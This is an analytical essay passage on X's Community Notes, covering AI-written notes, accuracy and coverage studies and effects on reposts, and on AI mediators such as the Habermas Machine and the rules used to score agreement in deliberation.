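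The raw figures, 13% and 18%, show which notes appeared on X. The adjusted ratings are better evidence of whether AI can write notes as well as people do, and they suggest it can. We can learn little from either about training on the score, because Li and Bakker's writer used general-purpose models with written instructions, and past ratings affected it mainly through a final ClaimOpinion check.

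One measure in the study didn't come from Community Notes raters. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources. The sources in AI notes scored 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for those in human notes. However, they could match only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes. A note can also misrepresent a reliable source.

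### Who writes and who decides

Defenders of AI writers point out that people still decide which notes appear. Li and colleagues argue that trust in Community Notes comes from who evaluates the notes, regardless of who writes them. Miller and colleagues add that AI notes reach posts nobody else covers. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. The daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% in the year after X allowed AI writers.

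The 42% may overstate the gain. Miller and colleagues take it to mean that people saw no need for an alternative, but some of them might have written a note if the AI hadn't written one first. Still, human note writing doesn't seem to have collapsed. Purnell counted between 54,000 and 70,000 human notes a month up to March, and going by the June figures, everyone except the Community Writer wrote roughly 60,000 in four weeks.

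Saving raters' time is also a benefit. Purnell calculates that contributors supplied 304 ratings for every AI note that became Helpful, compared with 908 for every human one. Volunteers who waste less time on hopeless notes can rate others, and may be more willing to keep rating.

The vote is a limited safeguard because people can vote only on notes that someone proposes, and a note can do damage before the vote is over. Columbia Journalism Review reported that an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed an inaccurate note about the "No Kings" protests. A screenshot of the note spread the false claim before contributors had finished rating it.

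AI note writing is formally open to outsiders. Of 65 accounts that began the qualifying process, 32 submitted notes for rating and 19 were still active. Young published the code for his writer in *World's First AI Community Note*, and X has released the code for the Community Writer. In practice, the news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people who control them as "hobbyists and researchers". Purnell, writing in June, said the operators were unknown and warned that a few of them could give the notes a consistent slant.

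In September, six accounts running X's Community Writer produced more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes rated Helpful, according to *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* (DiResta, 2026). X, which sets the quotas and the scoring rule, therefore also writes most of the notes readers see.

Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same API and has the same quota as everyone else. But outsiders have to pay for Grok and for access to posts on X, which are among the most cited sources in notes. X also forbids people to use its API or content to train "a foundation or frontier model", so a competitor who copied the Community Writer's code might not be allowed to train an equivalent of CN Grok.

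About 9% of the notes from X's accounts become Helpful when deleted notes are included. DiResta says this rate is similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. X's lead therefore seems to come more from volume than from better notes. If X changed how it trains CN Grok or selects posts, more than half of the published notes could change. Raters could reject any bad notes, but they could not approve notes the Community Writer had stopped proposing unless somebody else wrote them.

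## What measures outside the scoring rule show

Contributors' ratings can't show whether Community Notes are true, what readers do after seeing them, or which posts never get a note, so researchers have to measure these things with other judges or other data. Such measures are "outside" because the designers did not build or train the system to score well on them.

### Are the published notes accurate?

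The best-known accuracy figure comes from John Ayers and colleagues, who studied a random sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines from December 2022 to December 2023. Evaluators working with an infectious-disease physician and a virologist rated 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate because scientists still debated the conclusion, and 0.5% inaccurate, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. The sample contained 205 notes, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, so only one was rated inaccurate. With a sample of that size, the true share of entirely accurate notes is plausibly between 94% and 99%.

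The judges had relevant expertise and did not rely on the raters' votes. But only 1.4% of the notes in that period were about vaccines, and one of the researchers said the vaccine notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation". Evaluators can also check a claim about vaccines against years of published research, which they can't do for an hour-old rumour about a ballot box.

The accuracy of published notes doesn't measure how many accurate notes go unpublished. Suppose contributors write 1,000 notes, of which 800 are accurate. If the scoring rule publishes 100 notes and 97 of them are accurate, the accuracy rate is 97%, but readers never see the other 703 accurate notes. A rule that published 600 notes, 582 of them accurate, would have the same accuracy rate and show readers six times as many accurate notes.

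Wack and Warren (2026) make a broader but rougher comparison in *Fact-check?*. They took a 10% sample of replies from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok whether a post was true. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Community Notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts it judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true.

By these figures, Grok rated roughly one in five of the posts with a visible note as true. The notes on those posts were not necessarily wrong. In 37.4% of these cases, the note did not dispute the main claim but dealt with framing, missing context, outdated information or a side detail. In the others, either the note or Grok could be mistaken. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other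 only 59.3% of the time, so using professionals would not have settled every case.

### Dependence on professional fact-checkers

Contributors seldom cite professional fact-checkers, but raters tend to like notes that do. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, confirmed both findings in 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025. They also cite a report by the Spanish foundation Maldita.es, which found that 8.3% of all proposed notes were published, compared with 12% of those citing a fact-check.

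Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found fact-checkers' articles in 3.5% of notes. In the United States, 21.3% of notes that cited these articles reached Helpful status. The rate was 26.9% for writers on the right of the model's axis of disagreement and 17.6% for writers on the left. Raters may trust conservatives more when they cite a source that conservatives often distrust. But fact-checkers may also choose posts that are easier to refute, in which case the citation itself would help a note less than it seems to.

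Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found established news outlets in at least a quarter of all notes, but counting links probably understates how much contributors rely on professionals. DiResta, whose AI writer covers US elections, found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the AI has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what an official has already said.

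Community Notes could therefore suffer if it helped to replace the fact-checkers it relies on. Stewart and colleagues report that Meta gave money to nearly three-quarters of the organisations in the main international fact-checking network. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and adopt a system modelled on X's.

### What readers do after seeing a note

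In a 2022 survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues measured whether people agreed less with a post's claim after seeing a note. They found that asking whether the post was accurate, as many studies do, missed a substantial part of the effect.

X also tested notes on the platform by comparing people who could see them with a control group who couldn't. Notes reduced likes and reposts by 25–34%, according to *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025). This experiment is good evidence of how notes affect individual decisions, but it can't measure their effect on a post's total spread. When one person decides not to repost, their followers may never see the post, including those in the control group.

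Slaughter and colleagues estimated the effect on total spread by tracking 40,074 posts from March to June 2023, all with at least one proposed note. A note became visible on 6,753 of them. For each of these, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose notes never became visible, with the weights chosen so that the average followed the same path as the post until its note appeared.

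Suppose a post has 400 reposts when its note appears, and its history up to that moment matches a weighted average of two comparison posts, with weights of 60% and 40%. If those posts end with 1,000 and 500 reposts, the estimate for the noted post without its note is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 800. If the post actually ends with 620, the note has prevented 180 of an expected 400 further reposts, or 45%. As a share of all 800 expected reposts, the reduction is 22.5%.

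| Measure | Fall after the note appeared | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

The two repost figures imply that about three-quarters of a typical noted post's reposts came before readers could see the note. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that in early 2025, half of notes appeared more than 15 hours after the post. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research that found about 50% fewer reposts when a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it takes about 48 hours.

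As a check, Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that extra hour. This makes it less likely that the spread of noted posts was already slowing for some other reason. It doesn't rule out an event that coincided with the note, such as a news report debunking the post.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) used difference-in-differences, a simpler method that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in noted posts and assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. They estimated a 62.0% fall in reposts. The published version's estimate was 61.2%, according to the University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*. The two research teams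 disagree about the size of the effect but agree that notes substantially reduce later reposts and usually come too late to stop the early spread.

Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues found that a note raised the odds of deletion by 103.4%, while the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports that noted posts were 32% more likely to be deleted. These figures are closer than they look, because the first is a change in odds and the second a change in probability. If 15% of authors would have deleted their posts without a note, the first estimate raises that to about 26% and the second to about 20%.

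Users do not seem to post more carefully after one of their posts receives a note. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares users whose posts received a visible note with users whose similar posts had proposed notes that stayed hidden. It finds no detectable fall in later misleading posts, although it relies on an automated score to identify them.

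### Which posts get a note

Coverage figures vary widely because researchers start from different sets of posts. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count from the programme's first four years, in which 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever showed one. The count excludes posts that nobody wrote a note for.

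Other researchers started from posts that somebody had doubted or judged misleading. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* covers 894 posts that fact-checkers in 22 countries found false or misleading around the 2024 European elections. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about that year's US election and found 209 did not show accurate notes, according to StratNews Global's *Community Notes On X.Com “Failing To Counter False” Claims On US Polls*.

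| Starting point | Share showing a note | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one proposed note | 13.55% | Juncosa and colleagues |
| Posts on which at least five users requested a note | 17.1% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Posts that users asked Grok to check | 3.3% | Wack and Warren |
| Posts that European fact-checkers found misleading | 11.7%, including other warning labels | Science Feedback |
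| Misleading US election posts examined by CCDH | 26% | StratNews Global |

Wack and Warren's figure is low partly because about half of the questioned posts were true, at least according to Grok. The European figure may be slightly too low because authors had deleted 19.5% of the posts by the time of the count, some perhaps because of a note.

Coverage also changes over time. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the share of notes rated Helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. AI writers can't explain that fall, because X admitted them only in September 2025. The share of writers still active six months after their first note also dropped, from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. Writers whose notes never appear are more likely to leave, so a low publication rate may eventually reduce the supply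 of notes.

### Polarising subjects and elections

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the model's line of disagreement against data X does not use, namely which members of parliament each account follows. In 13 countries, they placed users whose posts had received notes on the main political divide, then used each user's position to predict which side of the model's line those notes would fall on. Given one note from each side, the prediction would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Community Notes therefore does seem to look for agreement across real political divides, including outside the United States, where its designers first tested it.

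The same success makes notes on divisive subjects harder to publish. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined notes from one month before to one week after each of four elections.

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

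By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation became Helpful. The figures for all notes include the election notes, so the gap between election notes and the rest is somewhat larger than the table shows.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system "under-moderates" polarising content by design. Their data show fewer published notes on elections, but they didn't judge whether the unpublished ones were accurate. Some were probably partisan arguments that raters were right to reject. CCDH (2024) did consider accuracy, and it blames the consensus requirement for the missing notes. But CCDH is a critic of X and was looking for failures, so its 74% can't be taken as the rate for election posts in general.

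The requests to Grok are another check on the pattern, because the people making them were not choosing posts to test Community Notes. Among the posts in those requests, 20.2% of those about politics and government received a proposed note, compared with 15.2% of those about technology. But only 2.7% of the political posts showed a note, compared with 5.1% of the technology posts. So about one in seven political posts with a proposed note showed one, compared with about one in three technology posts. Contributors had noticed the political posts, but the notes they proposed on them failed more often at the rating stage.

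Notes can be missing even when fact-checkers work quickly. According to DiResta's account from October 2026, fact-checkers quickly wrote about the vote-rigging claims in the Los Angeles mayoral race, but no note correcting them passed. One race can't show how often this happens. Despite such failures, DiResta has supported the idea of Community Notes since 2022 and thinks the consensus requirement makes notes seem more legitimate.

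### Writing notes with a political opponent

Researchers can also ask people with no stake in the programme to judge the quality of notes, as Bertani and colleagues did for notes from before and after the switch to bridging. Juncosa and colleagues used this approach to test notes written in pairs. In summer 2023, they paid 432 American Democrats and Republicans to write notes on 40 political posts. Each person first wrote a note alone, then discussed the post with a partner in a chat window and wrote a joint version. Some pairs shared a party and others did not. The researchers randomly gave some pairs neutral names, such as "Participant 1", and others names that revealed their party, such as "Democrat 1".

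Another 1,610 people, half from each party, judged whether each note gave enough context, was fair and impartial, addressed the post's claims, read well and cited reliable sources. They then scored its overall helpfulness from 0 to 10. Three doctoral students from outside the United States also scored every note.

The students gave the joint notes an average rating of 3.4, compared with 2.9 for the notes people wrote alone. But everyone wrote the joint note second, so some of the gain may have come from having more time to think. The comparison based on randomly assigned names avoids this problem because the order was the same for all the pairs.

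| Judges | Average gain, party hidden | Average gain, party revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Three doctoral students | +0.76 | +0.16 |
| Democrats | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Republicans | +0.54 | −0.04 |

According to all three sets of judges, revealing the partner's party removed most or all of the benefit. This happened in same-party pairs as well as mixed ones, so hostility towards an opponent can't fully explain it. Pairs who knew each other's party also lengthened their notes less, but this accounted for only part of the difference.

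On posts from Republican accounts, mixed pairs improved their notes by 0.78 points and Republican pairs by 0.11. On Democratic posts, the mix of parties made no significant difference. Community Notes uses political diversity only when people rate notes. This experiment suggests diversity may sometimes help writers too, provided they don't know each other's party. But the participants were paid and worked to a time limit, and nobody ran their notes through X's scoring rule, so we can't tell whether the better notes would have been published more often.

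### Knowledge, reasons and results in deliberation

The main studies of Polis and AI mediators provide less evidence of this kind. It includes the bias tests on Anthropic's model and the outside panel that read the Habermas Machine's statements. But the headline results mostly concern votes, endorsement and changes of opinion, which don't show whether people learned anything, reasoned better or made better decisions.

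Researchers could fairly easily test whether participants gain knowledge by asking them factual questions before and after a session, and asking the same questions of people who did not take part. Because the Habermas Machine does not inform participants, any gain would have to come from other participants' opinions, which can also spread mistakes.

To measure the quality of reasons, researchers could have judges read what participants wrote before and after taking part, without knowing which was which. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues used a language model to find justifications in transcripts of online deliberations, and a similar method could work for the opinions people write for the Habermas Machine. It would work less well for Polis, where each statement is supposed to make one short claim, which leaves little room for reasons.

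Ratings taken at the start and end of a session don't show whether a change of opinion lasts, so researchers need to survey participants again later. In the virtual citizens' assembly, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. If support were 63% a year later, only 3 of the 15 points would have lasted. Even those 3 points might reflect a change in national opinion, so the researchers would also need to survey similar people who had not taken part.

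Policy results are the hardest to measure. Officials acted on vTaiwan's recommendations about Uber, but judging whether the resulting rules worked would require comparing fares, drivers' earnings and accidents with estimates of what they would have been under the rules the ministry would otherwise have written. A method like Slaughter and colleagues' synthetic control might help, using countries that regulated Uber without a public consultation, but countries are much harder to match than posts.

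### What an outside measure still assumes

An outside measure avoids using a score as evidence of its own success, but somebody still has to decide what is worth measuring. For example, a fall in reposts is a benefit only if the post was misleading.

The usual measures also leave out people who wrongly doubt something true. X lets contributors write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but its code prevents these notes from appearing under the post. Contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Raters marked these notes Helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes saying that a post was misleading. A study that measures only whether notes reduce reposts or agreement with a post would not count it as a loss that readers never see this reassurance. Professional fact-checkers have a similar bias in what they cover, since only 8% of their verdicts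 rate a claim true.

Accuracy can't determine how cautious a platform should be, though it seems a more neutral measure. Suppose one rule publishes 100 notes a day, 97 of them accurate, and a looser rule publishes 300, 270 of them accurate. The looser rule shows readers 173 more accurate notes and 27 more inaccurate ones. It is better if publishing an inaccurate note does less than about 6.4 times the harm of withholding an accurate one. Accuracy checks can produce these counts, but someone has to decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, as Wojcik and colleagues did when they set the original model's penalties.

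## Whether agreement is the right target

Choosing how cautious to be means weighing two kinds of error that everyone recognises as mistakes. Political theorists disagree about the more basic question of whether a divided group should even look for a text it can accept.

### The case for agreement

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. Patients who need a donated kidney, for example, cannot each have their own allocation formula, and one that half of them thought was rigged would be hard to defend. In the early 2000s, Americans were arguing about the allocation rules. Tessler and colleagues recount in their 2026 paper that critics asked whether the rules were unfair to older patients and ignored differences in medical urgency. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, doctors and patient groups widely praised a new formula that weighed ten factors.

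But a group can act together without agreeing on what to do, as long as it accepts a way of deciding, such as a vote. A group most needs an agreed text when nobody can impose the majority's choice. A treaty, for example, binds only the states that accept it. Tessler and colleagues suggest helping countries negotiate treaties as a more speculative use for an AI mediator.

Looking for support in every camp can also protect minorities. In the town, it stops the camp of 70 from closing the high street over the objections of the other 30. But it also protects whoever prefers things as they are. Suppose 80 residents want ramps so that wheelchair users can get into the shops, and 20 oppose them because they would lose parking spaces. The ramps would be built under a majority vote, but if both camps have to agree, the 20 can block them, and the wheelchair users, an even smaller minority, still can't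 get into the shops.

The best argument for agreement may be that people sometimes share a view without knowing it, so they can agree without anyone giving way. In private mediation, participants don't have to worry about what the others will think, so they may admit things they would never say at a meeting. A taxi driver who would not criticise taxis in front of colleagues could still vote for a mildly worded statement that the service should improve.

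### What Habermas said about consensus

The Habermas Machine takes its name from Jürgen Habermas's idea that deliberation under ideal conditions leads to agreement. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) calls this a misunderstanding of Habermas's theory.

Consensus has a smaller role in Habermas (2022), *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*. Citizens with no common religion or world view share a broad acceptance of the constitution and reach political compromises. Majority decisions are legitimate if everyone affected can take part and people have first discussed the arguments for and against. Even then, we can only presume that the result is reasonable, and we may be wrong. Palomo Hernández adds that Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" in the same article and values political disputes as a way of improving our beliefs.

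The designers did not invent their version, though. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, criticises Habermas for holding something similar. As she describes his theory, the more open and equal a discussion is, the more likely everyone affected is to accept the interests they really have in common. Real discussions always fall short of ideal openness and equality, which serve as a standard for judging them. So Habermas did connect agreement with ideal conditions, but a real discussion that ends without agreement hasn't necessarily failed. He asks participants to be open to agreement, which is a demand on how they argue.

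### A process that can't end in disagreement

Palomo Hernández's main objection is that the Habermas Machine requires agreement. People may learn a lot from a discussion in which they discover that their positions are irreconcilable, but the machine's design does not allow a discussion to end that way.

The machine always produces a winning statement, but participants can still say they disagree with it. The procedure would count that disagreement as a failure, even if it was well understood.

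Tessler and colleagues reply that the target can be broader than agreement. They borrow the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. In this sense, common ground can include a shared account of what is in dispute, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The group could use that account in a vote or a negotiation. Tessler and colleagues add that the system should not produce binding policies on its own.

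This meets the objection in principle, and it fits what Habermas says about compromise and majority decisions. But the machine would need changing, because the majority has little reason to rank a fair account of the dispute above its own view. In the example of the five residents, Ana, Ben and Cho wanted to close the high street permanently, while Dev and Eve wanted a trial of Sunday closures. A new draft could say that the group agrees the street is dangerous for children but disagrees about whether to close it. Ana, Ben and Cho would probably still prefer a statement calling for closure, which would win by 3 votes to 2.

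Designers could tell the model to write only accounts of the dispute, or score drafts by whether each side recognises its own position. Either change would give the model a new target, and the 56% preference for its statements over human ones doesn't measure how well it would meet that target.

### People who never speak to each other

Because participants in a Habermas Machine session work alone, nobody has to defend an opinion to another person. Palomo Hernández concludes that participants can't be changing their minds because of an exchange of arguments between them. This goes too far, because people's written opinions contain reasons, which can reach others through the group statements. But participants can't ask each other what they meant or tell each other that they are wrong.

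In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that disagreements and emotional responses are useful because they help people understand each other's values. He also points out that the designers measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other. Participants may have agreed on wording without addressing the underlying tension.

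Tessler and colleagues accept much of this. They write that private digital mediation mostly lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that people who don't trust each other may fail to carry out a policy they all support in principle. They defend online mediation on the grounds that it can include far more of the people a decision affects. They say it is an empirical question whether agreements last without trust. A few more survey questions in the original experiments would have begun to answer it.

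An AI mediator also doesn't have to keep people apart. Tessler and colleagues cite a study by Gelauff and others of small-group discussions on Stanford University's online platform. Participants rated discussions with an AI moderator about as highly as those with a human, including on whether the group had considered opposing arguments. The objection that participants don't talk to each other therefore applies more to private mediation than to AI.

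Sætra also fears that the tool could become a "consensus machine" if people trust its apparent neutrality. People might instead distrust it, since some distrust algorithms even when the algorithms do better than humans, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Sætra suggests testing whether people judge the same statement differently when it comes from an AI rather than a human mediator.

This would show which tendency is stronger, but not how carefully people had read the statement. To measure that, researchers could insert an opinion that nobody in the group had expressed and count how many people noticed it under each label.

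### The nature of the agreement

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) thinks AI can benefit deliberation but raises concerns about the nature of the agreement it generates and whether that agreement is morally inclusive. He connects these concerns to practical autonomy, roughly people's ability to decide what to do for their own reasons.

Suppose Ana comes to support the Sunday trial. A shopkeeper's opinion may have persuaded her that a permanent closure would stop deliveries. Or the system may have predicted that she would accept almost any plan described as "a first step" and chosen a draft containing those words. Her endorsement could be the same in both cases, although only the shopkeeper's opinion gave her a reason to support the trial.

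Human mediators also choose words for their effect, and Ana can criticise a statement before the group settles on a final one. But a system that predicts everyone's reaction to 16 drafts has more opportunity to find wording that wins agreement without giving people a good reason to agree. Widening the idea of common ground to include accounts of disagreement doesn't solve this, because a system can word those for effect too.

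A better answer would be to show participants where the words came from. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes linking each clause of a statement to the contributions that influenced it. The system would test a link by removing the contribution, writing the clause again and comparing the two versions. Ana could then find out whether "a first step" came from another resident's argument or only from the model.

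### Who sets the questions and owns the machine

Oleart and Palomo Hernández object to the setting in which such tools operate. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, they argue that treating democracy's problems as solvable by technology takes the politics out of them and bypasses the organisations that usually link citizens to government. Palomo Hernández argues in the earlier article that such organisations connect a small discussion to the wider public. People who each write privately to a machine can't discover that they agree and start a campaign.

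The same article examines the sample questions that a language model used to generate topics for the experiments. One was whether horoscopes are good for people to read. Another was whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, wording that can suggest those taxes have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández says the designers could instead have included subjects such as the regulation of big technology companies.

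Palomo Hernández also suspects that research like this helps Google by making AI look socially useful and so reducing demands for regulation. Palomo Hernández gives no direct evidence that this motive influenced the design, but thinks it would be irresponsible to assume that it didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas himself made a broader complaint early in his career, criticising elites for turning questions about the good life into technical problems for experts, which removes the need for public discussion.

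Part of this objection is easy to answer. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that people could use the machine on questions they had chosen themselves. Tessler and colleagues also suggest that a political party might use it to write its platform, but they leave open who should train and run the system. The objection to a large company controlling it therefore still stands.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, but they think the models can strengthen the informal public discussion around those decisions. On this view, residents could use an AI mediator to clarify their differences before an election, but a high score would not justify the council adopting the mediator's statement as policy.

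### The value of conflict

Mouffe rejects agreement as the aim. She argues that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that no rational consensus can include everyone. In her view, theorists who hope for such a consensus neglect the passions and group loyalties that politics depends on. She calls her alternative "agonistic pluralism", from the Greek word for a contest, and wants democracies to direct those passions towards democratic ends.

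The town's statement C, "The council should listen to residents", shows what she might be worried about. It gets 95 votes, and the dispute about cars disappears from the official result although nobody has changed their mind.

Knops (2012) replies that Mouffe's own theory depends on the idea of a rational consensus. He reinterprets conflict as a stage in moving from a more partial consensus to a less partial one. For example, shopkeepers whom an earlier agreement had ignored might protest, and the next agreement would take deliveries into account. This plausibly describes how a town's politics might develop over several years, but it is less useful to a group that has an hour to produce one text.

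Tessler and colleagues cite Mouffe when they suggest that a mediator could point out differences which the whole group recognises as legitimate. This would keep the conflict visible, but it wouldn't satisfy Mouffe's concern for passion and loyalty, because a calm paragraph noting that 30 residents disagree is a poor substitute for a protest organised by those residents.

### Other targets

A system could aim for something other than a shared statement. Each alternative would define success differently and would still need a scoring rule.

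| Target | What would count as success | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | People in every camp endorse it | How much support is enough, and which camps count |
| Map of disagreements | Each side recognises its own position and what is in dispute | How many positions to show |
| Proportional set of statements | Every large enough group with similar views gets a statement it likes | How many statements to allow, and how to measure liking |
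| Better reasons | Arguments on each side improve, even if nobody changes position | Who judges the arguments |

A map avoids the pressure to agree, and Polis already draws one. But deciding whether a map is a good one takes us back to the problem of choosing the groups. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes measuring how evenly a discussion is spread across clusters of similar contributions:

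$$H=-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is cluster $k$'s share of the total. If each resident makes one contribution, the town's camps of 70 and 30 give a score of 0.61. If an analyst splits the camp of 70 into groups of 50 and 20, the score rises to 1.03, even though residents' opinions haven't changed. The proposal does recommend checking that the clusters are stable, and it treats a high score as necessary but not sufficient for diversity.

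Generative social choice, a method developed by Fish and colleagues, aims to produce a set of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. Lazar and Manuali explain that a language model writes new statements and predicts how much each participant would like them. The method's main criterion is that a group must not be ignored if it is large enough to deserve a statement and all its members would like some statement.

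Suppose the town wants five statements to represent its 100 residents, so a group of 20 is large enough to deserve one. Twenty residents want the cars gone immediately, and each would rate "Close the street now, without a trial" at least 4 out of 5. If all 20 are represented only by the Sunday trial, which they rate at 2, the group counts as ignored and the set fails the test. Replacing a near-duplicate elsewhere in the set with the statement they like would fix this. The formal test is fairly weak, though, because a group counts as ignored only if every member gets a statement they rate below the required level, which is 4 here.

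This target works well against empty statements. Nearly everyone can approve of "The council should listen to residents", but few would say that it fully expresses their view, so it could not replace all five statements. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is high for a subject on which a single shared statement might be very vague. Like endorsement, however, this rating is close to what the method is designed to raise.

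The guarantee covers smaller minorities when the set contains more statements. With five statements, a group of 19 has no guarantee, but with ten statements a group of 10 does. The five statements may also contradict each other, so the town still has to decide what to do about the cars.

Better reasons are the hardest target to score. A judge may mistake fluent writing for good argument, which would favour people who write well. Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a benchmark, built from 2,000 expert evaluations, in which language models consistently overrated answers written by other models. If participants used an AI coach to express their arguments, as Tessler and colleagues suggest they might, a language model judge could reward the coach's style.

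### An experiment on consensus and diversity

*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these aims directly. Sixteen master's students in four groups discussed two disputed climate policies in the Netherlands. One would require homeowners to improve their buildings' energy performance, and the other would expand offshore wind power in the North Sea.

Each group had one 15-minute discussion with each of two AI facilitators, which sent a message after every two and a half minutes of chat. The consensus facilitator summarised the discussion, identified common ground and suggested a compromise. The diversity facilitator looked for a viewpoint missing from the discussion, using profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people. It then described a person with that viewpoint and gave evidence for their objections.

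Xia and colleagues examined whether the discussions caused group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way push each other further that way. With the consensus facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in their initial direction. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. With the diversity facilitator, most groups became more moderate. Participants also said they learned more from it and better understood the reasons for other opinions, though they did not report noticeably more respect or empathy for those opinions.

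With so few groups, these differences could easily be due to chance. The groups also started from different average opinions under the two facilitators. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive.

The study is still useful because it shows how two reasonable measures can give conflicting results. Suppose four people rate a policy at 2, 2, 2 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and after a discussion all of them rate it at 2. By the measure used for the Habermas Machine, group agreement has risen from 50 to 100. By Xia and colleagues' measure, the group has polarised, because its average was already against the policy and fell further, from 3 to 2.

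Moderation isn't a neutral measure either. If three people oppose a policy because they correctly believe it won't work, a facilitator that weakens their opposition makes the group more moderate but less correct. Even the diversity facilitator mostly kept people where they were. It reduced the number who moved further in their group's original direction, but didn't significantly increase the number who moved the other way.

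### Letting participants choose the rule

If every target involves a contestable choice, participants could make that choice themselves. Mouffe quotes the political theorist Seyla Benhabib's account of Habermas, in which a discussion must give everyone an equal chance to speak and let participants challenge both its topic and its rules. On this account, people who can't question the scoring rule lack a right that a proper deliberation would give them.

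*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes scoring each draft statement with a weighted sum of its predicted endorsement, how well it covers the different clusters of opinion, and how well it represents minority clusters, minus a weighted penalty for leaving out important criticisms. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree in advance on a range for each weight and sign a "deliberation constitution".

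The table gives an invented example with two drafts, scored with two sets of weights.

| Draft | Endorsement | Coverage | Minority representation | Omitted criticism | Score with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Inclusive | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The popular draft wins when endorsement has a weight of 0.7, and the inclusive one wins when the weight is 0.4. If the constitution allows any weight from 0.4 to 0.7, whoever sets it can choose the winner. Participants who want control therefore need to agree on exact weights, or at least see the results at both ends of the range.

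They also need a way to agree on the weights. If the town puts the rule to a majority vote while everyone is thinking about the high street, the camp of 70 will probably choose majority rule. If the choice has to be unanimous, the 30 can hold out for a rule that suits them. The town would do better to choose a rule for the next year's decisions before anyone knows what they will be. Someone in the majority on cars might be in the minority on schools, so they would have a reason to consider both positions. John Rawls's "original position" is a stricter version of this idea, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own circumstances and interests.

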